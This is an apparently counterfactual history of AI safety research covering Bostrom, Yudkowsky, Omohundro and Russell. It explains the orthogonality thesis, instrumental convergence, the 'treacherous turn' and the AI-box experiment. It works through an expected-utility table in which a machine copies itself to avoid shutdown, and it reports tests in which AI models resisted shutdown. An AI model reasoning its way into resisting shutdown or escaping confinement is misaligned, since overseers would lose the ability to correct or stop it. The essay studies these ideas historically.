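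Yudkowsky's Institute had added to this talk with its yearly Singularity Summit, but he does not seem to have been the main cause. AAAI named Good, Vinge and Isaac Asimov's robot stories when it described the panel's task. The New York Times added Joy, Kurzweil and the newly opened Singularity University. All of these would still exist in the narrow scenario, so the panel would probably have met anyway.

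Its members were sceptical of an intelligence explosion, of a "coming singularity" and of a large-scale loss of control. The group that studied these subjects recommended telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and focusing on "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Even so, members agreed that research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable. Some also wanted a better definition of an intelligence explosion, so that researchers could work out how likely one was.

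The other two groups dealt with nearer problems, including privacy, malicious software that learns about its victims, and who is liable when an autonomous system makes a harmful mistake. Mitchell told The New York Times that he had arrived thinking Joy's and Kurzweil's predictions were far off. He said the meeting made him want to speak out more, particularly about how much data companies and others were collecting on people's private lives.

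Little happened for several years. Six panel members presented the discussions at a conference in July 2009, in a one-hour session announced in IJCAI's *Twenty-first International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2009). The chairs had still not issued a final report by 2012, when a book on the singularity reprinted the interim one, Horvitz and Selman's *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2012). In a comment printed with it, the AI researcher Itamar Arel attributed the report's outlook to disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that dismissing human-level AI might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions".

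The panel's main successor came in 2014, when Stanford University accepted Horvitz's proposal for a hundred-year programme with a new study every five years. His framing memo, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (2014), listed eighteen topics, including loss of control and how to specify and verify safe behaviour. He still expected delays in putting useful AI to work to outweigh the concerns some people had raised. The programme gave these questions a respectable place to be studied, but it was a periodic survey of all the effects AI might have on society, not a research field on safety.

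### No organiser, or no powerful AI?

Good's paper is the best evidence that an organiser was missing. He had the main ideas, saw the need for an association and left others to create it. Wiener was famous, but readers who agreed with him had no organisation to join. Fourteen years after urging his colleagues to work on the problem, Etzioni joined a panel that was still recommending a first look at it. By contrast, Yudkowsky found donors, staff and readers from 2000 onwards, when AI was not much more alarming than in 1994, so weak AI did not prevent all organised work on the danger.

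Yet the AAAI panel did have an organiser, Horvitz, who had far more standing in the profession than Yudkowsky. He could bring together famous researchers and publish in the name of their own society. The researchers looked at the arguments and mostly found them unconvincing. Horvitz and Selman explained part of the difference from 1975 by saying that the biologists had faced urgent questions because they had just learned to alter genetic material, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing. The biologists had even paused some of their experiments without an outsider spending years persuading them.

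In *Intelligence Explosion*, the slides for a talk about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that its members had seen no urgent need to act and had found the warnings from outside AI too alarmist. Many researchers had since changed their minds, he wrote, mainly because "machine perception is starting to work (finally!)". Computers could now begin to see and hear, so older techniques for reasoning and planning could be used in the real world. Samuel had pointed to much the same obstacle in 1981, when he wrote that people had underestimated how hard it was to connect computers to the world, especially through vision.

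This is good evidence, but not conclusive. Good and Vinge had given reasons to prepare before AI became powerful, and the profession's delay does not show that those reasons were bad. By 2014 the Singularity Institute and Bostrom's institute had been making the case for years. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Singularity Institute donor Jaan Tallinn, published Selman's slides. In one of them, Selman recommends "Friendly AI by design", which he credits to Stuart Russell. "Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's term. Selman may have changed his mind because of machine perception and still have learned how to describe the problem from Yudkowsky's circle, directly or through others.

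The two explanations predict different things about AI researchers who had little or no contact with that circle. If AI had been too weak, some of them should have started work on safety soon after neural networks began to succeed in 2012, in several places and because of what they saw in their own systems. If an organiser was essential, such people should be rare even after 2012, and most newcomers should trace their interest to the Institute, its donors or its readers. It would also help to know whether concern grew before AI improved. The timing favours the first explanation, since there were still only two major institutes in early 2012 and the field grew quickly in the next four years. But Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in the same period, so the dates alone cannot show whether better AI or better advocacy caused the growth.

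The two explanations are also compatible, because powerful AI could give researchers a reason to care without making clear what they should do. Selman reported that more of his colleagues now thought human-level AI was approaching, but that they had no consensus on how to respond. He suggested provable limits on a system's behaviour, or separate programs to monitor it while it ran. The panel had already asked for research on verification in 2009, so the profession might well have started with that if it had built the field alone.

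## Nick Bostrom and the Future of Humanity Institute

Nick Bostrom had been asking in print how to control a superintelligence since 1997, twelve years before the AAAI panel met. He grew up in Sweden and studied philosophy, mathematics, physics and computational neuroscience. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports that in the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online group of futurists that included Yudkowsky, and that the two often corresponded. Bostrom later founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote the book *Superintelligence*. He is the person most likely to have founded the field if Yudkowsky hadn't, but their long acquaintance makes it hard to tell which ideas each got from the other.

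### Bostrom's worries before 2000

Bostrom (1997), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, mainly asked when computers would match the brain. He multiplied the number of neurons in the brain by the connections per neuron and their rate of signalling, and got about 10¹⁷ operations a second. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated 10¹⁴ by scaling up from the retina. If computers kept doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, the fastest would reach these speeds between 2004 and 2024. Bostrom expected superintelligence to follow soon after human-level AI, for much the same reason as Good.

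Only a short passage of the paper deals with danger. Bostrom wrote that people might see superintelligence as a threat to human survival, and that whether programmers could guarantee that it would be harmless was "a contentious topic". He expected somebody to build it even without a guarantee. He thanked Robin Hanson and others for their comments and did not mention Yudkowsky.

In a second paper, *Predictions from Philosophy?*, Bostrom (1997) went further and called for a new "philosophy of superintelligence". He wanted it to answer, among other things, whether programmers could make a superintelligent machine good and whether it could outwit people who had taken strict precautions. In one of his examples, engineers reward a machine with pleasure for solving a physics problem, but the machine can rewire itself, so it switches on the pleasure directly and ignores the physics. Bostrom concluded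 that the machine's final goal had to concern the outside world, and that a rule against rewiring its own motives might help.

Bostrom revised both papers in the autumn of 1998, when Yudkowsky was already active on the Extropians' mailing list. That September he had taken part in a debate there about Vinge's singularity, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserved fifteen posts from it. Some of Bostrom's wording may therefore date from after the two men met. But Bostrom can't have learned from Yudkowsky that a superintelligence would not automatically do what was right, because Yudkowsky believed until 2000 that it would.

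### The argument of December 1998

Some readers of LessWrong believe that Yudkowsky took the danger seriously only after arguing with people such as Bostrom. The mailing list's archive contains one of these arguments, in which Bostrom had suggested that people deciding how hard to push for the singularity should consider whether those now alive would survive it. Yudkowsky wanted to leave such moral questions to the superintelligences.

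Bostrom answered that he was "not at all certain that being superintelligent implies being moral". He thought a very intelligent being might recognise good and evil and still not care, so its makers should give it strong moral drives, linked to a moral system that places a high value on human survival.

Yudkowsky (1998) called this "exactly the wrong answer". He thought programmers should build an AI to look for correct answers, rather than give it values they had chosen. He worried that they might choose badly. A machine with too rigid a definition of "human", for example, might keep people alive for ever, screaming, and forbid them to change or die. Errors in its starting values might also grow as it became more intelligent. He even thought it would be immoral to ensure that the machines were kind to humans. He compared the singularity to a three-billion-ton truck that nobody could divert.

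Bostrom (1998) replied the next day that people should try to take control, and the earlier the better. He admitted that a mistake in the values might be fatal, but thought safeguards could reduce the risk. One example was a clause letting people overrule the machine's other rules by democratic decision. He added that even someone with Yudkowsky's views should protect humanity as a "moral insurance policy", in case human life turned out to have great value after all. He hoped to write a paper on controlling superintelligence over Christmas.

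A day later Bostrom told another member that the trick was to choose the machines' values so that they would not want to hurt us, which would make coercion unnecessary. In March 1999 someone on the list doubted that a superintelligence would care about anything as mundane as its supply of atoms. Bostrom replied that if it were even slightly better off with our atoms than without them, we could all be dead. Yudkowsky made much the same point in 2008 in one of his most quoted sentences.

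Bostrom already believed that people have to choose a superintelligence's values, the view for which Yudkowsky later became famous, while Yudkowsky believed the opposite. But Yudkowsky saw more clearly how badly an attempt to write down human values could go, and took this as a reason not to try. His later account of alignment combines Bostrom's view with the claim that nearly every simple way of specifying those values ends in disaster.

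The archive supports only part of the readers' claim. Yudkowsky had heard the case for building in values about nineteen months before he founded the Singularity Institute, so he did not start entirely from the "null string" described in *AGI Ruin*. But Bostrom did not persuade him at the time, and Yudkowsky traces his later doubts to thinking about his funder. The fallback morality he then tried to design resembles Bostrom's insurance policy, since both protect people in case a moral theory turns out to be wrong. He may have remembered the argument or reached the same idea independently.

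### Two papers that cite Yudkowsky

Once Yudkowsky had changed his mind, he and Bostrom influenced each other. Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* (2002) that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. He listed a "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might suddenly die out, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. In his example, someone asks a machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculator, killing the person who asked.

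For further analysis, Bostrom referred readers to *Friendly AI 0.9*, an early version of Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*. He also thanked Brian Atkins, the Singularity Institute's funder, for comments. Within a year or so of changing his mind, Yudkowsky had become Bostrom's reference on how a superintelligence could go wrong.

Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) describes a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories, and resists any attempt to change its goal. Bostrom argued that it would resist because an agent judges every option by its current goals, and giving up a goal usually makes it less likely that the goal will be achieved. He also found some comfort in this, because a machine that starts out friendly should want to stay friendly, just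 as a true friend does not want to become someone who would hurt you.

This paper cites Yudkowsky for "friendliness" as the machine's top goal and for the AI-box experiment, in which he played an AI confined to a computer and tried to persuade another person, by text alone, to let it out. Bostrom treated the experiment as preliminary evidence that confining a superintelligence might fail.

He did not want to slow AI down in either paper. He thought humanity would have to face superintelligence eventually, and that having it early would help against other dangers, especially nanotechnology. He ended the 2003 paper by recommending that people build it "with great care, as soon as possible".

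### The orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned his side of the 1998 argument into a general thesis. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can be pictured as perpendicular axes of a graph, with possible minds at nearly every point.

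Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. The obvious objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and act on it. Bostrom had several answers:

- David Hume may have been right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act without a desire.
- If Hume was wrong, an agent could still have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs.
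- High intelligence might not bring the relevant moral beliefs with it.
- A machine might work so differently from us that it has nothing like our beliefs and desires.

He also separated intelligence from full rationality. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Such a man may be irrational but could still be a brilliant planner. Similarly, a machine could be very good at achieving its goals but lack whatever else a fully rational agent needs to be moral.

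Bostrom accepted a few exceptions. A very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and a mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. A more important limit is that the thesis covers only which minds are possible, not whether dangerous ones are likely. To argue that they are likely, Bostrom relied on a further claim that it would be easier to build an AI that wants to count grains of sand or calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. That is a claim about engineering, which a careful definition of intelligence can't settle.

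The paper's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as surviving, keeping their final goals unchanged, improving their technology and acquiring more resources. Bostrom credited the underlying idea to Steve Omohundro. Even an AI whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips might go on gathering resources so that it could keep checking that it had made 32.

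Bostrom cited two works by Yudkowsky. From one he took a joke about old magazine covers on which monstrous aliens carry off attractive women, as though an alien would share the artist's tastes. He recommended the other for its discussion of how to give a machine suitable values. Neither citation supports one of the paper's main theses, but the connection went beyond them. The paper also cites two manuscripts from the Singularity Institute, and Muehlhauser commented on a draft. It opens with an image of a space of all possible minds in which humans form one tight cluster, which closely resembles an image in the Yudkowsky chapter containing the joke. By 2012 the two groups were developing their ideas partly in common.

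### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Two years later Bostrom put these ideas into a book-length case that the first superintelligence would, by default, destroy humanity. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Once an AI is about as capable as a person, it may improve very quickly, partly because it can work on its own design.
2. The first AI to do so may get so far ahead that nobody can stop it, and may then decide the future alone.
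3. Because of orthogonality, we can't assume that it will share human values.
4. Because of instrumental convergence, it will probably want unlimited resources and will want to remove anything that could interfere with it. Humans could interfere, and our bodies and surroundings are resources.
5. Unless its makers have already given it suitable goals, the likely result is human extinction.

Testing the AI first may not help, because an AI with bad goals has a reason to behave well while it is weak. Bostrom called its later change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". He had described the idea briefly in 2012, using the example of an AI whose goal is to calculate digits of pi and which cooperates with people until it expects that destroying them will yield more digits.

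Giving the AI a goal that sounds harmless may not help either. IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, summarised the three kinds of disastrous failure in the book. In perverse instantiation, the AI achieves its goal in a way its makers would hate. Told to make people smile, it might paralyse their faces into smiles. In infrastructure profusion, it turns everything within reach into equipment for pursuing its goal, as the paperclip maker does. In mind crime, it creates conscious minds inside its computations and mistreats them.

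The first two steps of the argument are the most open to doubt. If AI improves gradually, or if many systems of similar strength limit one another, no single machine will determine the future. Seth Baum, who works on catastrophic risk at a think tank, told Ough that AI now seems to be heading towards many systems. He was reluctant to call Bostrom's view a mistake, since there was little AI to study when Bostrom formed it. Burden et al. question another assumption, that a superintelligence would act to maximise some measure of value. Humans are intelligent and do not obviously behave this way.

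Yudkowsky's influence is clearest in the later chapters, which cover what goals to give an AI. Bostrom discusses at length coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal for an AI that would do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The case for doom depends much less on Yudkowsky. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes the book as a response to ideas Bostrom had met as a transhumanist two decades earlier, before the Singularity Institute existed.

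### How the institute began

The money for Bostrom's institute did not come through Yudkowsky. Ough traces it to James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who had produced a documentary featuring Bostrom. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told Bostrom that Martin was planning to fund research at Oxford about the future, and Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. In 2005 Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in its history. A small part of it went to the Future of Humanity Institute, enough to employ a few people for three years.

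The institute's early research was mostly about the ethics of human enhancement rather than AI. It also studied how one might copy a human brain into a computer. Bostrom's first researchers included Anders Sandberg, a fellow Extropian, and Toby Ord, who later helped to found effective altruism.

The institute helped Yudkowsky a good deal in these years. In 2006 its staff helped start Overcoming Bias, the blog that carried most of his essays, and the institute sponsored it. In 2008 Bostrom and a co-editor included Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published by Oxford University Press. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky then wrote together, covers how to make AI safe as it approaches human intelligence and whether an AI could have moral status. Ough sees their partnership as the moment when Yudkowsky's unorthodox ideas entered academia.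 With so little schooling, Yudkowsky would have found it much harder to bring them there alone.

### *Superintelligence* without Yudkowsky

In the narrow scenario, where Yudkowsky never takes up AI, the institute would almost certainly still have opened in 2005, because Martin's wealth, Savulescu's tip and Bostrom's interest in extinction did not originate with Yudkowsky. It is less certain that Bostrom would have written the same book.

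According to Ough, Bostrom was writing a book about catastrophic risks in general when the chapter on AI grew until AI became the book's subject. Ough links the institute's turn to AI to the advances in machine learning of the early 2010s, which did not depend much on Yudkowsky. Bostrom had worried about the motives of a superintelligence since 1997. These are good reasons to expect that he would have come back to the subject.

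On the other hand, Bostrom spent much of the period from 2003 to 2012 on other things, while Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute worked on AI continuously. They gave him papers to cite, readers for his drafts and a colleague who thought nothing else was as important. Without them, he might not have expanded his chapter on AI into a book.

It seems more likely than not that Bostrom would have published a comparable book between 2015 and 2018, one to four years later than he did. There is perhaps a one in four chance that he would have written only the broader book, with AI as one danger among many. These figures are guesses based on what he had written before 2000 and on how striking AI became after 2012.

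Without Yudkowsky, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* would have had thinner chapters on choosing an AI's values, where he drew most on Yudkowsky, and perhaps a shorter discussion of whether an AI could be safely confined. The chapters on computing power and copying brains would have changed little, because they came from Bostrom's own early work and his institute's. The book would still have included orthogonality, and also instrumental convergence if Omohundro had still written his papers. Readers would have learned that superintelligence was dangerous, but they would have had less idea of what a technical researcher should do about it. Elon Musk, who praised the book and gave money to the institute, might have reacted to this version in much the same way.

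Bostrom therefore counts as independent of Yudkowsky on the basic concern, but only partly on the later ideas. He was much less independent of the circle in which both men started. Both learned from Vinge and argued with Hanson and the other Extropians. Without that whole circle, as in the wide scenario, Bostrom might have spent his career on probability theory.

### A field run by philosophers

A field that grew out of the institute would have had excellent terms and arguments but few staff. Bostrom told Ough that he wanted people who could work in areas without "a very clear methodology". The institute's researchers did not have to teach, and over time they faced less pressure to publish in journals. Sandberg described their usual approach as finding a neglected topic, showing that progress was possible, attracting bright people to it, and then moving on. They would have divided their attention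 among AI, engineered pandemics, nanotechnology and the far future.

This is a good way to get a shared vocabulary, and the Oxford name made outsiders more willing to listen. The academic journal *Futures* published a review titled *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015). Few people would have given that title to an essay about the Singularity Institute ten years earlier. The institute at Oxford also produced the Centre for the Governance of AI, which studies how society should manage the technology. It did some technical work as well. Owain Evans, one of its researchers, helped create a widely used test of whether AI systems give truthful answers, though this came after machine learning had produced systems to test.

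Carla Cremer, a former scholar at the institute, told Ough that much of its research was of low quality. She thought it was wrong to divide existential risk into separate categories such as AI and disease, because the same institutions and incentives raise many of the risks at once. A field led by philosophers might have had this argument earlier and more often than one led by programmers.

It would also have depended on a university. In late 2020 Oxford stopped the institute from hiring and restricted its fundraising. Relations with the Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, had been getting worse for years. One administrator calculated that it took 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the donor and the university had approved it. Some former staff also blamed Bostrom. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the institute had "constantly incurred heavy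 costs for being uncooperative", and Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran its programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 with a letter criticising Bostrom's management.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for an offensive email about race and intelligence that he had sent to the Extropians in 1996. Oxford suspended him during an investigation, which concluded that he did not hold racist views. The university closed the institute on 16 April 2024. According to Bostrom, the university told him that it lacked the capacity to manage the institute and that the email had played no part in the closure.

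The institute closed despite having no shortage of donors or recruits. It had attracted more money and attention than the faculty around it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. The faculty valued papers in prestigious journals, whereas the institute, according to its former assistant director Niel Bowerman, valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional institute in the same faculty, outlasted it.

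The institute's closure in 2024 did only limited harm to AI safety, because dozens of its former staff were already working at AI companies, think tanks and government agencies, and others soon found new places to continue. An earlier closure would have done far more harm in a world without Yudkowsky. With no Singularity Institute in California, an Oxford hiring freeze in 2010 might have stopped nearly all paid research on AI safety.

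## Steve Omohundro's argument about the drives of AI systems

Bostrom took the idea behind instrumental convergence from Steve Omohundro, an American physicist and computer scientist. In two papers he first posted in 2007, Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal will tend to protect themselves and gather resources. None of the early warnings had contained such a general argument. Even the LessWrong Wiki, which Yudkowsky's readers wrote, credits Omohundro with exploring the idea first, in its article *Basic AI drives*. He built the argument from a theory of rational choice that economists had taught for decades, so his case is a good test of whether somebody could reach one of AI safety's central ideas without Yudkowsky.

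### From software bugs to decision theory

Omohundro had a long technical career before he wrote about the dangers of AI. According to *Steve Omohundro* (Danaylov, 2014), he earned a doctorate in physics at Berkeley, became a professor of computer science at the University of Illinois, wrote the 3D graphics for the mathematical program Mathematica and built systems that learned to read lips. By 2007 he ran Self-Aware Systems, a Palo Alto company trying to build self-improving software.

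Omohundro described his route to the argument in a lecture at Stanford in October 2007, which he published as *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007). He started with software bugs, including an arithmetic error that destroyed a $500 million rocket in 1996 and a fault that gave 28 patients in Panama too much radiation. He had met the problem himself while helping to develop a programming language. Fifteen researchers and students had examined about 30 lines of its code over six months before one of them noticed a flaw. This convinced him that people should not judge whether code is correct, and he concluded that machines should write it.

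A program that writes software has to choose between methods without knowing how well each will work. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the standard theory of such choices in 1944, and Omohundro used it as the design principle for his systems. But a designer who followed it in the obvious way, by building a machine to maximise its own performance, would get a machine with no reason to avoid harming others. Omohundro therefore found the danger in his own company's plans. His lecture presents these ideas in a persuasive order, which may not be the order in which he had them, but every step comes from engineering or economics.

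### The derivation

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an agent has a utility function, which gives each possible future a number for how much the agent prefers it, and beliefs about how likely each future is after each action. To find an action's expected utility, the agent multiplies each future's utility by its probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest expected utility. For a chess machine, the utility of a future might be the number of games the machine wins in it.

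Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, applied this theory to a machine that can change its own design. The shorter *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which appeared in a conference volume in February 2008, was his attempt to make the case as directly as possible. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm makes every later action more effective, so improving itself is one of the most valuable things a machine can do for almost any goal.
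2. **Consistency.** Suppose an agent prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. It will drive in circles, using up time and fuel for nothing. A machine that examines its own design has a reason to remove such flaws, and an agent without them behaves as if it maximises expected utility.
3. **Protecting the goal.** If someone replaces the goal of winning at chess with another, the machine will win fewer games. By its present goal that is a bad outcome, so it has a reason to prevent the change.
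4. **Self-preservation.** A machine that no longer runs wins no games.
5. **Resources.** More matter, energy, space and time help with nearly any task. Unless the utility function counts harm to others, the machine has no reason to care whom it takes them from.

Omohundro grouped the results into four drives: efficiency, self-preservation, acquisition and creativity. By creativity he meant the search for new ways to raise utility, which he hoped might produce music and poetry. He used "drive" for a tendency that appears unless the designers give the machine goals that work against it, so he was not claiming that disaster is certain. He called the choice of utility function the critical issue in his talk at the Institute's Singularity Summit that September, which he published as *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007).

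In a March 2008 talk, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he also described three exceptions in which a machine might change its own goal. Its utility might depend on the contents of its stored utility function. It might delete parts of the function it does not expect to use, if storing them takes up too much memory. Or it might adopt a goal of revenge and reveal it, to deter attackers. He credited this last case to Carl Shulman, a young researcher who had commented on the paper.

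Avoiding circular preferences does not by itself make a machine resist its makers. An agent that always obeys its operators can also maximise expected utility, if its utility function ranks futures by how obedient it has been. The later steps of Omohundro's argument need a utility function about results in the world, such as games won. He assumed one because people build machines to get results.

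### A machine that may be switched off

Suppose a machine has a goal worth 100, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off before it finishes. It can prevent this, perhaps by copying itself to another computer, which would use resources worth 1.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 | 90 |
| Prevent the switch-off | 100 − 1 | 99 |

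The machine resists being switched off because resisting has an expected value of 99, compared with 90 for not resisting. It doesn't need to fear death or dislike people. It would resist as long as doing so lost less than 10 in value, which is the probability of a switch-off multiplied by the value of the goal. In a later article, quoted in Hot Air's *Why there will be a robot uprising* (2014), Omohundro argued that if the machine expects the roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has a reason to stop the roboticist permanently.

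The result depends on three assumptions. The machine's goal must stay fixed, because a machine that changed its goal whenever its operators asked would have no reason to preserve the old one. The machine must also have enough foresight to know that it can be switched off and that copying itself would help, and it must place no value on obedience.

Changing the last assumption is harder than it sounds. Suppose the designers give the machine a utility of *u* if it lets someone switch it off. Leaving the switch alone now has an expected utility of 90 + 0.1*u*, which exceeds 99 only if *u* is above 90. But if *u* is above 100, the machine does better by getting people to switch it off than by doing its job. The designers have to choose a number between 90 and 100, and if resisting has no downside for the machine, the number must be exactly 100. Stuart Russell later proposed a different solution,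 making the machine uncertain about what its goal should be.

A modest goal may not solve the problem either. In *This Is What Happens When You Teach Machines*, a book excerpt published in the Daily Beast, James Barrat asked Omohundro about a robot told to play one game of chess and then shut down. Omohundro answered that because the robot could not switch itself back on, it might first check that it had really played the game and was not inside a simulation, and it might decide that the check was worth "all the resources of humanity". This example assumes an agent that acts on even a tiny chance of error, and a designer could try to build one that stops when it is sure enough.

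### Whether real AI systems fit the argument

Omohundro expected people to accept the argument and start designing safer systems. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), some audience members stood up red in the face and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. Others told him the argument applied only to evolved animals, or only to machines built on logic.

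The better criticism is that the AI systems people train need not be agents of this kind. Responsible Intelligent Systems, in *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), objected that a program's goals have no meaning outside the space of possibilities it searches. An ordinary chess program compares moves on a board, and being unplugged is not one of them, so a stronger program is no more likely to guard its power supply. This is correct about chess programs, but Omohundro was writing about machines that can reason about the world and themselves, and his argument becomes relevant once people build them.

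In a discussion on the newsletter Human Progress, one writer argued that self-preservation comes from natural selection, and that engineered systems lack it unless someone builds or evolves it into them. When someone called a missile self-preserving up to a point, the writer replied that a missile does not want to survive and only follows a strategy, such as getting close to its target and then detonating. But under Omohundro's theory, a machine need not value survival for its own sake. The missile's survival matters only as long as it helps to hit the target, as one would expect from the theory.

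On training, Omohundro replied that designers and evolution both shape minds for a purpose, even when those minds are far from rational. He described a model of this in a 2011 talk (the abstract is on the same page as his *Society International Talk*, 2014). In the model, a fully rational designer builds a mind with limited computing power, and that mind still shows the same drives in many circumstances. This makes the drives plausible in trained systems, but how plausible depends on what the training rewards.

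*AI models may be developing a 'survival drive'*, an article in The Week, reports that some AI models resisted shutdown in tests by Palisade Research, which had no robust explanation for it. Trained systems can therefore behave as Omohundro predicted, but the tests don't show that they do so for the reason he gave. A model that has learned from human writing might instead be copying how people, or robots in fiction, react to such a threat.

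### Contacts with the Singularity Institute

Omohundro's earliest recorded contact with the Institute is his Summit talk of 9 September 2007. They must have been in touch before then for the Institute to invite him, but it is unclear when that began. In the talk, he referred to a passage by Good that Yudkowsky, who spoke before him, had just quoted. Omohundro was on the Institute's advisory board by 1 October, and the Institute recorded a 25-minute interview with him later that month.

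In the Summit talk, Omohundro said he had already written a paper with the full argument and a mathematical appendix. A few weeks of contact probably could not have produced that paper, though several years of reading Yudkowsky could have helped. Metacast's *Provably safe AGI, with Steve Omohundro* dates the idea to his years at Illinois, which would make it older than the Institute. His website does not support this, and the podcast's summary may have confused two parts of his career.

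His writing is better evidence of his independence from Yudkowsky. He relied on von Neumann and the economists who followed him. He also proposed his own remedies, and in doing so drew a comparison with the American Constitution and praised Bhutan's measure of national happiness. But he moved among people who already discussed superhuman machines. The slides for his Stanford lecture quoted Good and Kurzweil, and during the lecture Eric Drexler, a pioneer of nanotechnology, interrupted to correct him. He was therefore less independent of the wider movement than of Yudkowsky.

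The blogger Peter (2008), in *Steve Omohundro on AI Risks*, noticed that Omohundro's main concerns resembled Yudkowsky's. He thought Omohundro was more likely to convince mainstream researchers, partly because his argument did not depend on claims about how fast AI would take off. Peter also reports that Omohundro had largely stopped trying to create intelligent software because he doubted that he could specify its goals safely. Shulman had helped to change his mind by finding a flaw in Omohundro's plan for an AI that would shut itself off after a set time. The flaw involved how the AI would weigh outcomes in the unlikely case that physics differs from what it appears to be.

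Shulman was close to the Institute, which published his paper on the drives in 2010 (listed in the EA Forum's entry *Basic AI drive*). So people around the Institute probably influenced what Omohundro did about the danger more than his argument for it. Without Yudkowsky, there is perhaps a four in five chance that Omohundro would have published much the same argument by 2010. The estimate isn't higher mostly because the date of first contact is unknown. He might also have gone on building self-improving software for longer.

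### What Omohundro could have started alone

Omohundro had papers, talks and a company, but no research institute, students or major funder. Stanford and the AGI conference gave him audiences that did not depend on Yudkowsky, but his largest audience in 2007, at the Summit, did. About 1,000 people and more than 40 media outlets attended. He later spoke at events run by Bostrom's institute and by effective altruists, who had also built the kinds of organisations he lacked.

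Omohundro presented his argument about the drives at an AGI conference in Memphis attended by about 130 scientists. Another speaker there asked the audience whether they should go ahead at full speed even if general AI had a high likelihood of causing human extinction, and Omohundro was shocked to see half of the audience raise their hands. A show of hands is a crude poll, and some people may have been joking, but a founder of AI safety would have had to look beyond the researchers most interested in general AI for most of the field's first members.

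By 2011 Omohundro had a research programme. He wanted to begin with deliberately limited AI systems and use mathematical proof to guarantee that they ran only on approved hardware, stayed within their allotted resources and shut down when they should. These systems would then help people design more powerful ones. He acknowledged that such proofs are only as good as the models of hardware and software behind them. The plan had much in common with the verification research the AAAI panel had recommended, and computer scientists could have worked on it without first accepting that superintelligence was near.

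But Omohundro did not spend those years recruiting people to carry it out. Many of his talks in 2009 and 2010 were about cooperation in biology and economics, or about humanity becoming a "global brain". In 2016 he was still calling for a rigorous science of goal-driven systems. He praised one start on it, a formal model of the drives by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, who was then running MIRI.

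The chance that Omohundro alone would have started a field by 2015 is therefore small, perhaps one in twenty. Without Yudkowsky, Omohundro's argument would more likely have reached other researchers through Bostrom, who had already written about machines that protect their goals and turn the Earth into paperclip factories. But Bostrom would first have had to read it in the proceedings of a small AI conference or hear it in one of Omohundro's talks.

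## Stuart Russell and the university route

Stuart Russell, a British computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, had the students, university post and professional standing that Omohundro lacked. He wrote the standard AI textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig. Three years before Yudkowsky published "Coding a Transhuman AI", Russell asked in print what would happen if AI succeeded. But he took about twenty years to turn the question into a research programme, and by then one of Yudkowsky's readers had helped to build several of the organisations around Russell.

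### A question in the textbook

The first edition of the textbook, from 1995, has a section called "What if we do succeed?" In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), Russell said that people in AI did not seem to be thinking much about this, probably because success was too far away. The book became required reading at hundreds of universities, so many students had the question in their textbook, but hardly any went on to research it.

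Russell also tried to interest his colleagues in the long-term effects of major advances in AI. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he ran a workshop in the late 1990s called "The Big Picture" and came away with the impression that most people in the field did not want to focus on these effects. Other workshops on human-level AI dealt with whether anyone could build it. Almost nobody in the profession had heard of Yudkowsky at the time, so he cannot have caused their lack of interest.

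Russell mostly worked on other things. Since his doctoral research in the 1980s, he had studied how a machine can make good decisions with limited computing power, because a perfectly rational machine would have to plan over the entire future of the universe. In a 2023 profile for *Time*, Henshall writes that Russell became preoccupied with the textbook's question only about a decade earlier.

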